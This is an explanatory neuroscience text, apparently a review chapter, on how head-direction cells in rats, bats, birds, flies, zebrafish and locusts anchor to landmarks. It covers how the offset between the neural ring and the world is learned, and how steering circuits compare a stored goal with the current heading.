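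A cue that the experimenter has overlooked, such as smell, can also preserve the offset. Mice can use smell to anchor their head-direction cells when they cannot see, so a scent on the floor might keep the preferred directions where they were while the card turns. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that nothing outside the ring sets the offset. Turning the floor together with the card removes the conflict, but if the preferred directions then rotate by the full amount, the experimenter cannot tell whether they followed the card or the floor.

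Drift can also make the card seem to set the offset when it doesn't. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports that in some sessions with mice that could neither see nor smell, the drift depended on how the animals turned their heads, and the decoded heading covered less total angle than the real one. If an animal turns left more often than right, the accumulated error could happen to reach 90 degrees, the same shift a quarter-turn of the card would cause. Turning the card left in some sessions and right in others exposes the mistake.

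Page and Jeffery (2018), in *Landmark-Based Updating of the Head Direction System by Retrosplenial Cortex*, describe cells recorded in a room with two compartments that shared a layout but had visual cues facing opposite ways. The cells were in the retrosplenial cortex, which passes information about the surroundings to the head-direction system. One group fired when the animal faced one direction in the first compartment and the opposite direction in the second. Another group fired for two opposite directions within each compartment. Unlike head-direction cells, both groups lost their directional tuning in an open field.

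If we pool the data from the whole room, cells of both kinds have two preferred directions 180 degrees apart, which a ring with a winding number of two would also produce. But within each compartment, cells in the first group have only one preferred direction, and their reference direction changes by 180 degrees between compartments.

For some cells, the number of preferred directions depends on the symmetry of the room. *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex* compared enclosures that look the same only after a full turn with ones that look the same after a half or a quarter turn. These cells had as many preferred directions as the enclosure had matching orientations. An experimenter who recorded them in an enclosure with fourfold symmetry could wrongly attribute their four preferred directions to the ring rather than to the enclosure.

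Some cells with two preferred directions do not fit this pattern. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* discusses an earlier finding that some cells near the hippocampus developed two preferred directions when experimenters manipulated two landmarks. The two directions were not always opposite, and the relative strength of the peaks changed from trial to trial. These cells also did not shift together with ordinary head-direction cells recorded at the same time, so a single offset cannot describe both. Experimenters should therefore check that a cell keeps a constant angle to other head-direction cells before using it to measure φ.

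### Bats on Latham Island

The laboratory results are puzzling when applied to natural surroundings, because the most prominent distant landmarks at night, the Moon and the stars, move. If head-direction cells followed them as they follow a card, the offset would change through the night, and the cells would make a poor compass.

Outdoors, where experimenters cannot rotate large landmarks, they can record neurons while parts of the scene appear and disappear. For *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025) caught six Egyptian fruit bats in mainland Tanzania, implanted electrodes, and took the bats to Latham Island, which is uninhabited and measures about 350 by 250 metres. The bats flew freely in sessions of 30 to 50 minutes, carrying a device that recorded their neurons and their position. Of 406 neurons, 97 were head-direction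 cells, with preferred directions spread evenly round the circle. The team measured flight direction instead of head direction because it could measure that more reliably, and the two usually agree closely in these bats.

The team first tested whether each cell kept the same preferred direction all over the island. It might not have, because cliffs, boulders and tents blocked much of the view, and a bat saw different landmarks from different places. The west and south shores run at roughly 90 degrees to each other, so cells that aligned with the nearest shoreline would have preferred directions about 90 degrees apart on the two shores. The median difference was less than 30 degrees. The team also divided the island into overlapping squares 40 metres wide and found that most cells had similar preferred directions across them. Some neurons seemed to have only local preferred directions, but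 they were weakly tuned everywhere, so they are poor evidence that preferred directions vary by location.

Preferred directions also stayed the same when bats flew over parts of the island they had never visited. Two bats flew out over the ocean, one of them 282 metres from shore, and the few cells recorded on those flights also kept their preferred directions.

Palgi and colleagues tested the Moon's influence by comparing the same cells with the Moon visible and not visible. When it was not visible, the Moon was below the horizon for ten cells, and clouds hid both the Moon and stars for another ten. Preferred directions stayed much the same. The shifts had a standard deviation of 29 degrees, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But if the bump had depended on the Moon to hold its offset, it would have drifted much further over the hours that separated some of the recordings.

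The team gives several reasons for ruling out a magnetic compass. The best is that the preferred directions rotated between flights outdoors and flights inside a tent on the island, even though the magnetic field was the same in both places. In a separate laboratory experiment, the team altered the magnetic field while recording from the bats' hippocampus, a different brain region, and again found no support for a magnetic explanation.

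The offset took several nights to settle. On the first two nights, some cells changed their preferred directions considerably within minutes, including one that moved by 123 degrees between the first five minutes and the next five. Three cells that the team shows from the fourth and fifth nights moved by seven degrees or less. The team could not follow individual cells from night to night, so the comparison is between different cells, but changes in the bats' behaviour or in recording quality do not explain the difference. Palgi and colleagues add that a magnetic compass should have been stable at once, because the magnetic field was present from the start. That argument is weaker than the one from the tent, since an animal might also need time to link a magnetic sense to its ring.

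The team concludes that the bats learned a configuration of many landmarks, mostly by sight. If the bats had used a single landmark, each cell's preferred directions would have converged on it, and the team found no such convergence. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on ruling out alternatives, because nobody moved the landmarks to test whether the cells' preferred directions moved with them.

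The evidence also bears more directly on what maintained the offset than on what first set it. Five of the six bats spent their first night outdoors under a visible Moon and stars. Palgi and colleagues suggest that the bats may have used these until they had learned the landmarks. Recordings from later nights cannot exclude this, because by then the landmarks would have been enough on their own.

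### Why a surplus of north-tuned cells is not a fixed offset

Recordings from a migratory seabird seem to show a different kind of compass. On their first migration, young streaked shearwaters fly straight over mountains towards their wintering grounds, while adults follow the coast. *A Review of Neurologgers for Extracellular Recording of Neuronal Activity* reports that many of the young birds fall and die on the way. This suggested to the researchers that the young birds do not know the terrain and rely on an internal compass, so they looked for cells that might provide one.

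In a study published in 2022, Susumu Takahashi and colleagues took ten chicks from their burrows and let them walk about in a furnished room and on a cliff facing the sea (Doshisha University, *Following the Inner Compass*, 2022). About a fifth of the cells in the medial pallium, a region that probably corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus, fired more when the bird faced a particular direction. More of these cells preferred north than other directions at both sites, whereas in rats and bats the preferred directions are spread evenly. Takahashi's team took this as a sign that the birds use the Earth's magnetic field.

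It is tempting to say that the shearwater's ring has its zero point fixed at north, but a surplus of north-tuned cells and a fixed offset are different things. A cell at ring position p has the preferred direction

θ = p − φ

The surplus depends on how many cells there are at each position p. The offset φ is the same for all of them.

Suppose a bird has 100 head-direction cells and 40 of them have preferred directions within 45 degrees of north, where an even spread would put 25. If a white card sets the offset, turning the card a quarter-turn clockwise rotates every preferred direction, so the 40 cells now centre on east. The offset has changed, but the surplus remains. Conversely, a ring of 100 evenly spread cells could keep the same offset for life without favouring any direction. The bats on Latham Island were close to this case, at least while the team recorded them.

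A surplus can still be evidence about the offset. Rotating an even spread of preferred directions produces another even spread, so an experimenter who records different cells at two sites cannot tell from the overall distribution whether the offset has changed. In an uneven spread, the crowded part works as a marker. Finding it at north in both the room and the cliff-top site suggests that φ was the same at both, provided the crowding always belongs to the same part of the ring. But the crowding might instead form afresh at each site, with more cells becoming tuned to whichever direction matters most to the bird there. Ruling this out would require recording the same cells at both sites.

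Finding a stable offset would also not show what keeps it stable. The magnetic field is a good candidate because it points the same way at both sites, but other cues that the sites share might do so too. Researchers can separate these possibilities by using electric coils to turn the magnetic field by 90 degrees while leaving the room as it is. If the field sets the offset, the preferred directions of all the cells should turn by 90 degrees, and the surplus should turn with them.

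## How the link between landmarks and ring is learned or built in

Rotating a cue can show that a landmark sets the offset, but not how seeing the landmark places the bump at a particular point on the ring. Connections in the brain must link each view of the white card to a ring position, and an animal might be born with these connections or learn them. In 1995, Skaggs and colleagues worked out how a brain could learn them, and experiments on flies and fish have since supported their main idea.

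### A rule that links views to ring positions

The model adds visual cells to the ring attractor and its rotation cells. A visual cell fires only when a particular feature is at a particular angle to the rat's head. For example, one cell fires when the card is straight ahead and another when it is on the left. Every visual cell connects weakly to every cell on the ring.

These connections change according to a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two cells that are active together. Let W be the strength of the connection from a visual cell to a ring cell. Over a short interval it changes by

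ΔW = a (M f(r) − W) v

where v is the firing rate of the visual cell, r is the firing rate of the ring cell, a is the learning rate and M is the maximum strength. The function f is high when the ring cell fires strongly and low when it is almost silent. Because of the factor v, a connection changes only while its visual cell is firing. During that time, the visual cell's connections to the bump get stronger and its connections to the rest of the ring get weaker.

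The whole process has four steps:

1. The bump forms somewhere on the ring.
2. When the animal turns, the rotation cells move the bump through the same angle.
3. At each heading, the visual cells for the current view fire together with the ring cells in the bump, and the rule changes their connections.
4. After many turns, each view has strong connections to only one part of the ring, and pulls the bump there whenever it appears.

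For example, suppose the card hangs on the north wall, the rat faces only north, east, south or west, and the ring has only four positions, 0, 90, 180 and 270. The rat then has four views, with the card ahead, on the left, behind or on the right. Each view connects to every ring position, which makes 16 connections, and all of them start at a strength of 0.5. Each time a view occurs, its connection to the active ring position moves halfway to 1, and its other three connections move halfway to 0. This is the rule above with a = ½, M = 1 and f equal to either 1 or 0.

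The rat starts facing north, and the bump happens to be at 90. The connection from "card ahead" to 90 rises to 0.75, and the other connections from that view fall to 0.25. The rat then turns right to face east. The rotation cells move the bump to 180, and the card is now on the left, so the connection from "card on the left" to 180 rises to 0.75. Likewise, "card behind" becomes linked to 270 and "card on the right" to 0. After a second full turn, the strong connections are at 0.875 and the weak ones at 0.125, and after five turns they are at about 0.98 and 0.02.

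Now suppose the bump slips in the dark and ends up at 270 while the rat faces east. When the light comes on, the card is on the left, and this view excites position 180 much more than any other. The bump moves back to 180, which restores the offset of 180 − 90 = 90 degrees.

The offset is 90 only because the bump was at 90 when the rat first faced north. The table shows which ring position each view activates after learning, for each possible starting position of the bump.

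| View (heading) | Start at 0 | Start at 90 | Start at 180 | Start at 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card ahead (north) | 0 | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Card on the left (east) | 90 | 180 | 270 | 0 |
| Card behind (south) | 180 | 270 | 0 | 90 |
| Card on the right (west) | 270 | 0 | 90 | 180 |

All four columns describe equally good compasses. In each, every heading has its own ring position, a quarter-turn to the right moves the bump by 90 degrees, and the card corrects slips in the same way. This is because the ring is the same at every position and the visual connections all start equal. Shifting the starting bump by some angle therefore shifts every later bump position and every learned connection by that angle, and changes nothing else. In a real brain the connections would not start exactly equal, so the offset would also depend on their starting strengths.

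The model also explains why a card controls the ring less in rats that experimenters have disoriented before each visit. Each view becomes linked to many ring positions, so its influence on the bump is weak. Skaggs and colleagues predicted that nearer landmarks would similarly have a weaker and less precise influence, because their direction changes more as the rat moves. In a cylinder 76 centimetres across, a rat that steps ten centimetres sideways from the centre changes the direction of a card on the wall by up to 15 degrees, and that of a landmark halfway to the wall by up to 28 degrees.

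### The same rule with inhibitory connections

The fruit fly's counterparts of head-direction cells are called compass neurons. The axons of the visual neurons that reach them run all the way round the ring and overlap with every compass neuron, as the model requires. However, these visual neurons release an inhibitory transmitter, so they suppress compass neurons instead of exciting them.

The learning rule must then have the opposite sign and weaken the connection between a visual neuron and a compass neuron that are active together. In the four-view example, "card ahead" would come to inhibit positions 0, 180 and 270 but barely inhibit 90. The bump would settle at 90, where inhibition is weakest, so the table would stay the same.

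In *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues recorded from 73 compass neurons while a bright bar flashed at random positions around the fly. The bar inhibited almost every neuron at some positions and not at others. In most neurons, the pattern of visual responses matched the neuron's tuning to heading, which they measured while the fly steered a virtual scene by walking. Suppressing two types of visual neuron weakened the inhibition.

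The locations of 21 compass neurons on the ring could be identified. Across flies, a neuron's location did not predict which bar positions inhibited it most, although in one fly two adjacent neurons responded to adjacent positions. The connections therefore form an orderly map in each fly, but the map's offset differs between flies.

### Changing a fly's offset

Seelig and Jayaraman had already found that the offset between a stripe and the bump differed from fly to fly. It sometimes changed between trials but seldom within one. Their results also show that the scale of the map is flexible. The screens covered only 270 degrees, and the stripe jumped from one edge to the other behind the fly. One trip across the screens moved the bump through all 360 degrees of the ring, so each degree on the screens corresponded to about one and a third degrees on the ring. If a fly had a built-in map from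 visual angles to ring angles, we would expect a quarter of the ring to go unused.

Each fly might be born with its own offset, so differences between flies do not prove that the offset is learned. A better test is to choose an offset and try to make a fly adopt it. Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, did this with tethered flies that were beating their wings. They used light to create an artificial bump and moved it through eight positions on the ring, turning the scene to match. They kept the angle between scene and bump at 90 degrees, in one direction or the other, regardless of the fly's original offset.

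After five minutes the team stopped the stimulation and let the fly steer the scene. The bump now followed the scene at roughly the new offset. In 25 trials with a single stripe, the resulting shift did not, on average, differ significantly from the imposed one. The procedure did not work in flies without the light-sensitive protein. It also failed when the team moved the artificial bump in darkness, which shows that the bump has to be paired with a view.

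The flies did not need to experience every heading to adopt the new offset. When the artificial bump covered only half the ring, 6 of 10 flies adopted it for the whole scene. When the bump covered 60 degrees, 7 of 20 did. A fly sees most of its surroundings at once and the bump is wide, so even a small range of headings changes many connections. Turning signals can then carry the bump, at the new offset, into the rest of the ring, where the remaining connections adjust.

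Fisher and colleagues found evidence that ordinary activity can also change the offset, even though the artificial bump was about 13 per cent brighter than a natural one. They let 19 flies walk in a virtual scene with one bar, then for 20 minutes in a scene with two identical bars on opposite sides, and then with one bar again. With two bars, the offset switched back and forth between two values about 180 degrees apart. When one bar returned, the offset in about half of the experiments either kept switching for several minutes or settled at a new value.

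They also recorded from single compass neurons before and after such training. The visual responses changed most in neurons whose activity had varied with the fly's heading during training. Neurons that had not varied with heading hardly changed, though their flies had seen the same kind of scene. Seeing the bars was therefore not enough to change the responses, as a rule based on joint activity predicts. The evidence is modest, because only 4 of 22 neurons changed clearly more than any neuron in the control flies.

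### What a fly keeps from one scene to the next

A single fly can have different offsets in different scenes. Kim and colleagues showed ten flies a forest and an open space in turn. The shift in offset between the two scenes varied from fly to fly, but each scene's old offset usually returned when the scene was shown again. Skaggs and colleagues' rule allows for this, because connections from inactive visual cells do not change. If two scenes activate different visual cells, learning the offset for one need not erase the offset for the other.

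The offset in one scene can be arbitrary and still determine the offset in a second scene that shares features with the first. Kim and colleagues made two artificial scenes, each with four horizontal bars, that matched best when one was rotated by half a turn. When flies went from one scene to the other, their offset tended to shift by about half a turn. The bump apparently followed the bars that the flies had already learned.

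Offsets across flies were consistent with an even spread for the forest but clustered for the open space, and Kim and colleagues do not know why. The cause could be a shared bias in the starting connections, or a tendency of flies to face a particular part of the scene when the bump first settles.

The strength of the link is separate from its offset. Fisher, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine promotes head direction plasticity during orienting movements*, studied four neurons that release dopamine onto the fly's ring. These neurons are most active when the fly turns, and their activity rises with turning speed. The team activated them while a bar circled the fly. For at least ten minutes afterwards, the bump followed the bar more accurately. Activating them in darkness had no such effect, and suppressing them during training left the bar with less influence on the bump.

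However, the average offset did not shift. Dopamine seems to control when and how strongly a fly learns the link between views and ring positions, but not which position goes with which view. This timing is useful because a fly walking straight sees the same view for a long time. If it learned at a constant rate, that view would gain too much influence over the ring.

### What fixes the handedness

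Turning signals fit any offset equally well, but not a reversed map. In the four-view example, suppose "card ahead" is linked to 90 and "card on the left" to 0. The rotation cells and the view then conflict on every turn. When the rat turns right from north to east, for example, the rotation cells push the bump from 90 towards 180, while the new view pulls it towards 0.

Kim and colleagues tried to teach flies a reversed map, in which the bump moves in the opposite direction from usual when a stripe moves. For ten minutes they moved the stripe one way around the fly and an artificial bump the other way around the ring. In the two-minute test that followed, the map was reversed in four of eight flies, normal in three and unclear in one.

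The visual connections can therefore support either handedness. The wiring of the turning signals, which move the bump while the fly learns its visual map, probably determines which one normally develops. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a separate population of neurons whose turning signals move the bump in darkness. In Kim and colleagues' computer model, these signals also corrected a reversed map after prolonged turning. Nobody saw this correction in the flies, perhaps because the test was too short, so we do not know whether turning signals would correct a reversed map in a living fly.

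Zebrafish larvae provide independent support. In *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons* (accepted by *Nature* in November 2025), Tanaka and Portugues report that the bump moves anticlockwise, seen from above, when the fish turns right. The order of the cells round the ring is consistent across fish, but the offset varies, so cells tuned to a given orientation of the scene may be on the left of the brain in one fish and on the right in another. We would expect this if the wiring fixes the handedness and experience fixes the offset.

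### How two suns changed the winding number

Tanaka and Portugues also found that experience can change the winding number. They held fish larvae in gel, facing screens that covered 270 degrees, and imaged the larvae's head-direction cells. The fish could turn the scene by moving their tails, and the experimenters added slow rotations so that each fish saw the scene at many orientations. In a first experiment, the scene contained a bright patch like a sun and some dark bars, and the bump followed the scene in 15 of 25 fish.

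In the main experiment, the fish first saw a single sun without the bars for 12 minutes, then two identical suns on opposite sides of it for another 12, and then one sun again for the last six. With two suns, the scene looks the same after half a turn, so the fish cannot tell a heading from its opposite by sight alone.

One might expect the bump to switch between two offsets, as it did in flies. Instead, it went round the whole ring for every half-turn of the scene. Its position followed the equation

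b = 2h + φ

if we choose the sign of h so that the bump and the heading increase together. The fit was significant in 17 of 25 fish. When only one sun remained, the bump spent more time far from its original relation to the scene than it had before training. Fish that had seen one sun throughout showed no similar increase.

Tanaka and Portugues attribute the doubling to inhibition between cells on opposite sides of the ring. Suppose two such cells prefer north and south when there is one sun. With two suns, north and south look the same, so the view would excite both cells at once, but they inhibit each other. They therefore become tuned to different views, and the most different views are now a quarter-turn apart. If all the opposite pairs shift this way, half a turn of the scene covers the whole ring. This is possible because the visual connections reach every head-direction cell and have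 no fixed order.

The doubled map uses the ring well, since every distinguishable view has its own position. In the flies, a full turn often took the bump twice through the same half of the ring and skipped the other half. It is not clear why the two animals differ. The fish were held still, so their balance organs could not signal the rotations of the scene. In a freely swimming fish, signals from turning might prevent the doubling by moving the bump around the ring once per turn.

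The visual information probably reaches the fish's ring through the habenula, a small structure near the top of the brain. Cells on its left side respond to light, and their axons spread across the region where the head-direction cells receive their inputs. Tanaka and Portugues used a laser to cut the axons from one side or the other. The bump followed the scene much less well after cuts to the left axons than after cuts to the right ones, in groups of 13 and 15 fish. The bump survived and still responded to the visual motion that accompanies a turn.

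The same ring keeps working after losing most of its link to landmarks, so this result separates anchoring from the ring more directly than a cue rotation does. Tanaka and Portugues infer from the similar wiring in flies and the effects of training that the learning takes place in the habenula's connections to the ring, but this result does not show that.

### A map that locusts may share

Desert locusts, which migrate long distances in northern Africa and the Middle East, seem to have a different arrangement. Homberg, Hensgen and colleagues (2022), in *The sky compass network in the brain of the desert locust*, describe how the locust's brain combines the sun's position with the polarisation pattern of skylight, which depends on that position. Takahashi, Zittrell and colleagues (2022), in *Receptive field structures for two celestial compass cues at the input stage*, report that the cells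 bringing these signals to the compass contain the same inhibitory transmitter as the fly's visual neurons.

The locust's compass includes a row of columns across the middle of the brain. Different columns respond most strongly to different solar azimuths (the sun's horizontal direction relative to the animal). In *Integration of optic flow into the sky compass network in the brain*, Zittrell, Pabst and colleagues (2023) say that the columns together cover the full circle once, and that researchers assume the map is the same in all locusts. The paper contrasts this map with the flexible one in flies.

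The evidence comes from recordings of single neurons, which researchers combine into one map. In Zittrell and colleagues' own experiments, every neuron came from a different locust. If each locust had its own arbitrary offset, the combined recordings would show no relation between a neuron's column and its preferred azimuth, just as the combined fly recordings showed no relation between location and visual response. The locust map is orderly, which is good evidence that the animals' offsets are at least similar.

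The locust recordings are weaker evidence that the offsets are identical or inborn. With one neuron per animal, moderate differences between locusts are hard to tell from differences between neurons or measurement error. The map might also be learned, if the bump in young locusts tends to start in the same place. Researchers could test this by recording many columns at once in several locusts and by trying to shift the map through training, as Kim and colleagues did in flies. Zittrell and colleagues suggest that the contrast with flies might come from comparing different cell types. Alternatively, it might reflect the shape of the circuit, since the structure that forms a closed ring in the fly is open and kidney-shaped in the locust.

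Even a completely fixed map would link the ring to the sun, not to north. The sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so the ring's offset from north would change during the day unless another part of the brain corrected for the time.

If the locust map is inborn, only some ring circuits have an arbitrary offset. The four-view example supports the same conclusion even if the locust map is learned. We could set its 16 connections in advance to match any one column of the table, and the rat would have a working compass with a built-in offset from the first time it saw the card. Anyone who finds a new ring therefore needs to compare offsets between individuals, and try to change them, before calling the offset arbitrary.

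## How steering circuits use a heading whose zero point is arbitrary

Two flies with different offsets can both keep a straight course without knowing which way is north. To hold a direction, an animal only needs to know how far it is from that direction and which way to turn. If its brain stores the goal as a position on the same ring as the bump, the positions of the goal and the bump are enough to determine both.

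### Why the offset cancels

Let g be the goal, the heading the animal is trying to reach, measured from the same direction as h. Suppose the animal once faced its goal, and its brain stored the position of the bump at that moment, g + φ. Later the animal faces some other heading h, and the bump is at h + φ. A circuit that subtracts the stored position from the current one gets

(h + φ) − (g + φ) = h − g

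The offset has dropped out, so the circuit works equally well whatever its value.

For example, suppose an animal has an offset of 40 degrees and a goal heading of 200, measured clockwise from north. The animal faces 130, so the bump is at 170, and the stored goal position is 240. The bump position minus the stored position is −70, which means that the animal is facing 70 degrees to the left of its goal and has to turn right. As it turns, the bump moves from 170 to 240, where the difference is zero and the turn ends. In an animal with the same heading and goal but an offset of 300, the two positions would be 70 and 140, and the difference would still be −70.

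The offset cancels only if it has the same value when the brain stores the goal and when it uses it. Suppose a card on the north wall sets the offset, and an experimenter turns the card 90 degrees clockwise after the animal has stored its goal. The offset falls from 40 to −50, but the stored position is still 240. The animal now turns until the bump reaches 240, which happens when

h − 50 = 240, so h = 290

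The goal was originally 200 degrees clockwise from the card. The card is now in the east, at 90 degrees, and the animal has chosen 290 degrees, which is again 200 degrees clockwise from the card. This direction is correct relative to the card but off by 90 degrees relative to the room.

A steering circuit needs the right handedness and winding number, but it can work with any offset. With the more general equation b = kh + φ, the difference is k(h − g), so φ cancels but k remains. If k were −1, a circuit wired for the normal map would turn the animal left when it should turn right, and the animal would end up facing away from its goal. If k were 2, the difference would be zero both at the goal and directly opposite it, so the animal could settle facing either direction.

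### Flies steer by the bump

Flies hold courses that look arbitrary. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes a 2019 study in which Jonathan Green and colleagues tethered flies above an air-cushioned ball, inside a screen showing one bright bar. When a fly turned on the ball, the bar moved as a distant sun would. A fly that began with the bar 45 degrees to its right often kept it there for tens of minutes, and sometimes for over an hour. When the team made the bar jump to one side, the fly slowed and turned until the bar was back at the old angle. Larger jumps produced stronger turns.

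A fly could do all this without a compass by remembering the view and turning until it saw that view again. Green's team therefore moved the bump by stimulating the compass neurons. The flies slowed down and turned by an angle that matched the bump's displacement. This is good evidence that the bump affects steering, because a fly that only matched views would have no reason to turn when its compass neurons were stimulated.

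Another test uses a scene that looks the same in two opposite directions. In *Flexible control of behavioral variability mediated by an internal representation*, Dan, Hulse and colleagues let tethered flies steer a scene of horizontal bars, which were high in two opposite quadrants and low in the other two. The flies held their course for longer at one of two opposite headings and turned towards that heading more consistently. If they had steered by the view alone, they should have behaved identically at both.

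Jumps of the bump may explain the flies' uneven behaviour. In a similar scene, the bump sometimes jumped by 180 degrees, as it had in earlier experiments with two identical bars. It was least likely to jump from the position where it spent most of its time and most likely to jump from the opposite one. Dan and colleagues reproduced the uneven behaviour with a model that had a single stored goal and a bump that was unstable in this way. This match is less direct evidence than moving the bump, but the view cannot easily explain the unevenness because it was the same at both headings.

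### The goal signal and the comparison

Green's team concluded that some other neurons or connections must store the goal. Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2024 identified a goal signal and the cells that compare it with the heading.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied FC2 cells in the fan-shaped body, a structure near the fly's ring. These cells have their own bump, which moves from side to side across the structure. When a fly holds a steady course, its heading and its goal are the same, so either could explain the FC2 bump's position. To separate them, the team made the bar jump by 90 degrees every two minutes, held it there for two seconds each time, and analysed the jumps that occurred while a fly was walking straight. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees on average, and the FC2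 bump did not measurably move.

The team also counted only trials in which the fly later returned to its old course, because a fly that did not return might have changed its goal. This and the other requirements left 7 per cent of the trials, but the result was much the same when the team relaxed them and included 59 per cent.

If the FC2 bump signals the goal, moving it should change the fly's course. The team used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two sites for 30 seconds at a time. The sites were about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart, which corresponds to roughly half a turn. In 16 flies, the headings that the two sites produced differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees expected from the sites' exact positions. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch reliably between opposite headings.

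Stimulating the same site produced different headings in different flies, as expected if a fly's heading is the goal's ring position minus the fly's offset. A goal at ring position 240 should send a fly with an offset of 40 to a heading of 200, and a fly with an offset of 300 to a heading of 300. Mussells Pires and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the goal and the heading share one frame, which is plausible because each fly learns its own offset. But the team did not image the compass neurons in the stimulated flies, so it could not check whether each fly's heading matched its offset.

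The comparison takes place in 24 cells called PFL3, which receive both signals. Half of them send output to a steering area on the left of the brain and half to one on the right. Each cell is paired with a cell from the other half that receives the same goal signal but has a different preferred heading. When the fly faces its goal, the two halves are equally active overall. When it faces to the right of the goal, the left half is more active and the fly turns left, and the reverse happens when it faces to the left. Each half was most active when the fly faced about 70 degrees to one side of its goal.

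Activating the PFL3 cells' output on one side made flies turn to that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating a similar type of cell in the same area had no such effect, so lopsided stimulation alone does not explain the turns.

*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) independently reached the same conclusion about the PFL3 cells and also explains how a fly recovers when it faces directly away from its goal. In that position, as when it faces the goal, the two halves of the PFL3 population should be about equally active, leaving hardly any signal to turn. But flies turned as fast after the team rotated the scene by 180 degrees as after 90. Another group of cells, PFL2, was most active when the fly faced away from its goal. Stimulating these cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and made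 walking flies step backwards. The PFL2 cells seem to increase the speed of turning, while the PFL3 cells determine its direction.

The flies corrected their course vigorously after some rotations of the scene and not at all after others. The electrical changes in PFL2 and PFL3 cells were larger when a fly that had been holding a steady course corrected a rotation than when a wandering fly did not. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken goal-directed steering. If an experimenter moves a bump and sees no change in behaviour, the circuit that reads it may therefore have had little influence at the time.

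Monarch butterflies appear to have a similar goal signal. Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, recorded from neurons in tethered butterflies that flew in a fixed direction relative to a virtual sun. Some neurons changed their tuning when the team reset a butterfly's goal, but kept it when the team disturbed the compass so that the butterfly changed its heading.

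In all these cases, the offset has to stay the same for as long as the animal uses a stored goal. If the offset drifts by 30 degrees over several days, an old goal becomes wrong by 30 degrees. Westeinde and colleagues propose that the process that first stores the goal could keep updating it, so that the goal moves round the ring with the heading. Nobody has tested this in the fly. If it is right, the offset could drift far without affecting the animal's course.

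### Homing errors in rats

Experiments on rats have recorded or disturbed the heading signal without measuring a stored goal, so they test only part of the comparison. A 1997 experiment described by Dudchenko and colleagues resembles the worked example. Rats learned to find food on one arm of a multi-arm maze, with a white curtain as the main landmark. When the experimenters moved the curtain by 90 or 180 degrees, the cells' preferred directions and the rats' choice of arm usually turned with it. But the rats could see the curtain, so it might have guided their choice directly and moved the bump separately.

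Blindfolding the rats removes this possibility. In 2012, Stephane Valerio and Jeffrey Taube trained blindfolded rats to leave a refuge at the edge of a large round arena, find food and carry it back. They recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus as the rats did this. The further the preferred directions shifted while a rat was searching, the larger its error on the way home. We would expect this if the rat steers by the bump. If the bump has slipped 20 degrees too far clockwise, it reaches the stored position when the rat still has 20 degrees of its right turn left.

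Neuroscience News' *Researchers Explore How the Brain Perceives Direction and Location* reports that after a small error, the cells returned to their original preferred directions, which Valerio and Taube call resetting, and that after a large error, the preferred directions shifted permanently, which they call remapping. In the equation, resetting restores the old offset and remapping replaces it. A new offset need not disrupt later trips if the rat recalculates the way home each time, because the new value then enters both the heading and the goal. But a direction stored before the shift would be wrong by the full size of the shift.

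These results are correlations, so something else could have caused both the shift and the error. Butler, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Head-Direction Signal Plays a Functional Role as a Neural Compass*, therefore disturbed the signal by using light to switch off a brainstem nucleus that supplies an important input to the head-direction system. With the nucleus off and no visual cues, the signal no longer matched the rat's true heading. The rats made homing errors whose size and direction fell within the range of the signal's instability. Dudchenko and colleagues call this evidence indirect because the team measured the cells' drift and the homing errors in separate sessions. Switching off the nucleus might also have affected homing in some other way.

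Other evidence supports this. A 2025 study of mice, *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded grid cells, which fire at places that form a regular lattice. The lattice's orientation drifted while the mice found their way in the dark, and the drift correlated with the direction they took home. According to *Why Isn't the Head Direction System Necessary for Direction?*, rats with damage to the part of the thalamus where head-direction cells are common are more likely than healthy rats to carry their food to a place next to the refuge.

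### When behaviour does not follow the cells

In a 2001 experiment by Edward Golob and colleagues, which Dudchenko and colleagues also review, rats learned to find water in one corner of a square box with a card on one wall. They were then tested in a rectangular box with the same card. The rats chose the correct corner 78 per cent of the time, even though the preferred directions of their head direction cells had changed in 92 per cent of these tests. If the rats had been steering towards a stored ring position, many should have gone to the wrong corner when the bump shifted.

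The simplest explanation is that the rats used the card directly, since a rule such as "go to the corner on the left of the card" requires no compass. The stored goal could also have shifted with the bump, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Recordings of head-direction cells alone cannot rule this out, because they show only one of the two positions the circuit compares.

A 2017 study with a similar task found the opposite mismatch. The cells' preferred directions stayed stable over blocks of trials while the rats' choices of corner varied. Yet the rats became more accurate the longer those directions had been stable.

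Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) show more clearly when a rat needs the signal. Head-direction cells lose their directional firing when a rat is upside down. Upside-down rats could still find an escape hole when they started from either of two familiar places, apparently by habit, but they failed from a new place, where habit could not help. A good test of whether an animal steers by its ring must therefore use a task that the animal cannot solve by habit or by approaching something it can see.

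### When heading and goal share a frame

Moving the bump and measuring the animal's response shows which differences in position on the ring affect steering. The fly's steering depends on how far its heading is from the goal and on which side. If we moved the heading and the goal round the ring by the same angle, the two shifts would cancel and the fly would steer exactly as before, so these experiments alone cannot show what position 240 stands for.

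To say which course is correct, we need to know what connects each of the two positions to the world. Let φ be the offset of the heading, as before, and let ψ be the offset of the goal. The circuit then computes

(h + φ) − (g + ψ) = h − g + φ − ψ

The animal reaches its goal only if φ and ψ are equal. They start out equal if the brain stores the goal by copying the position of the bump.

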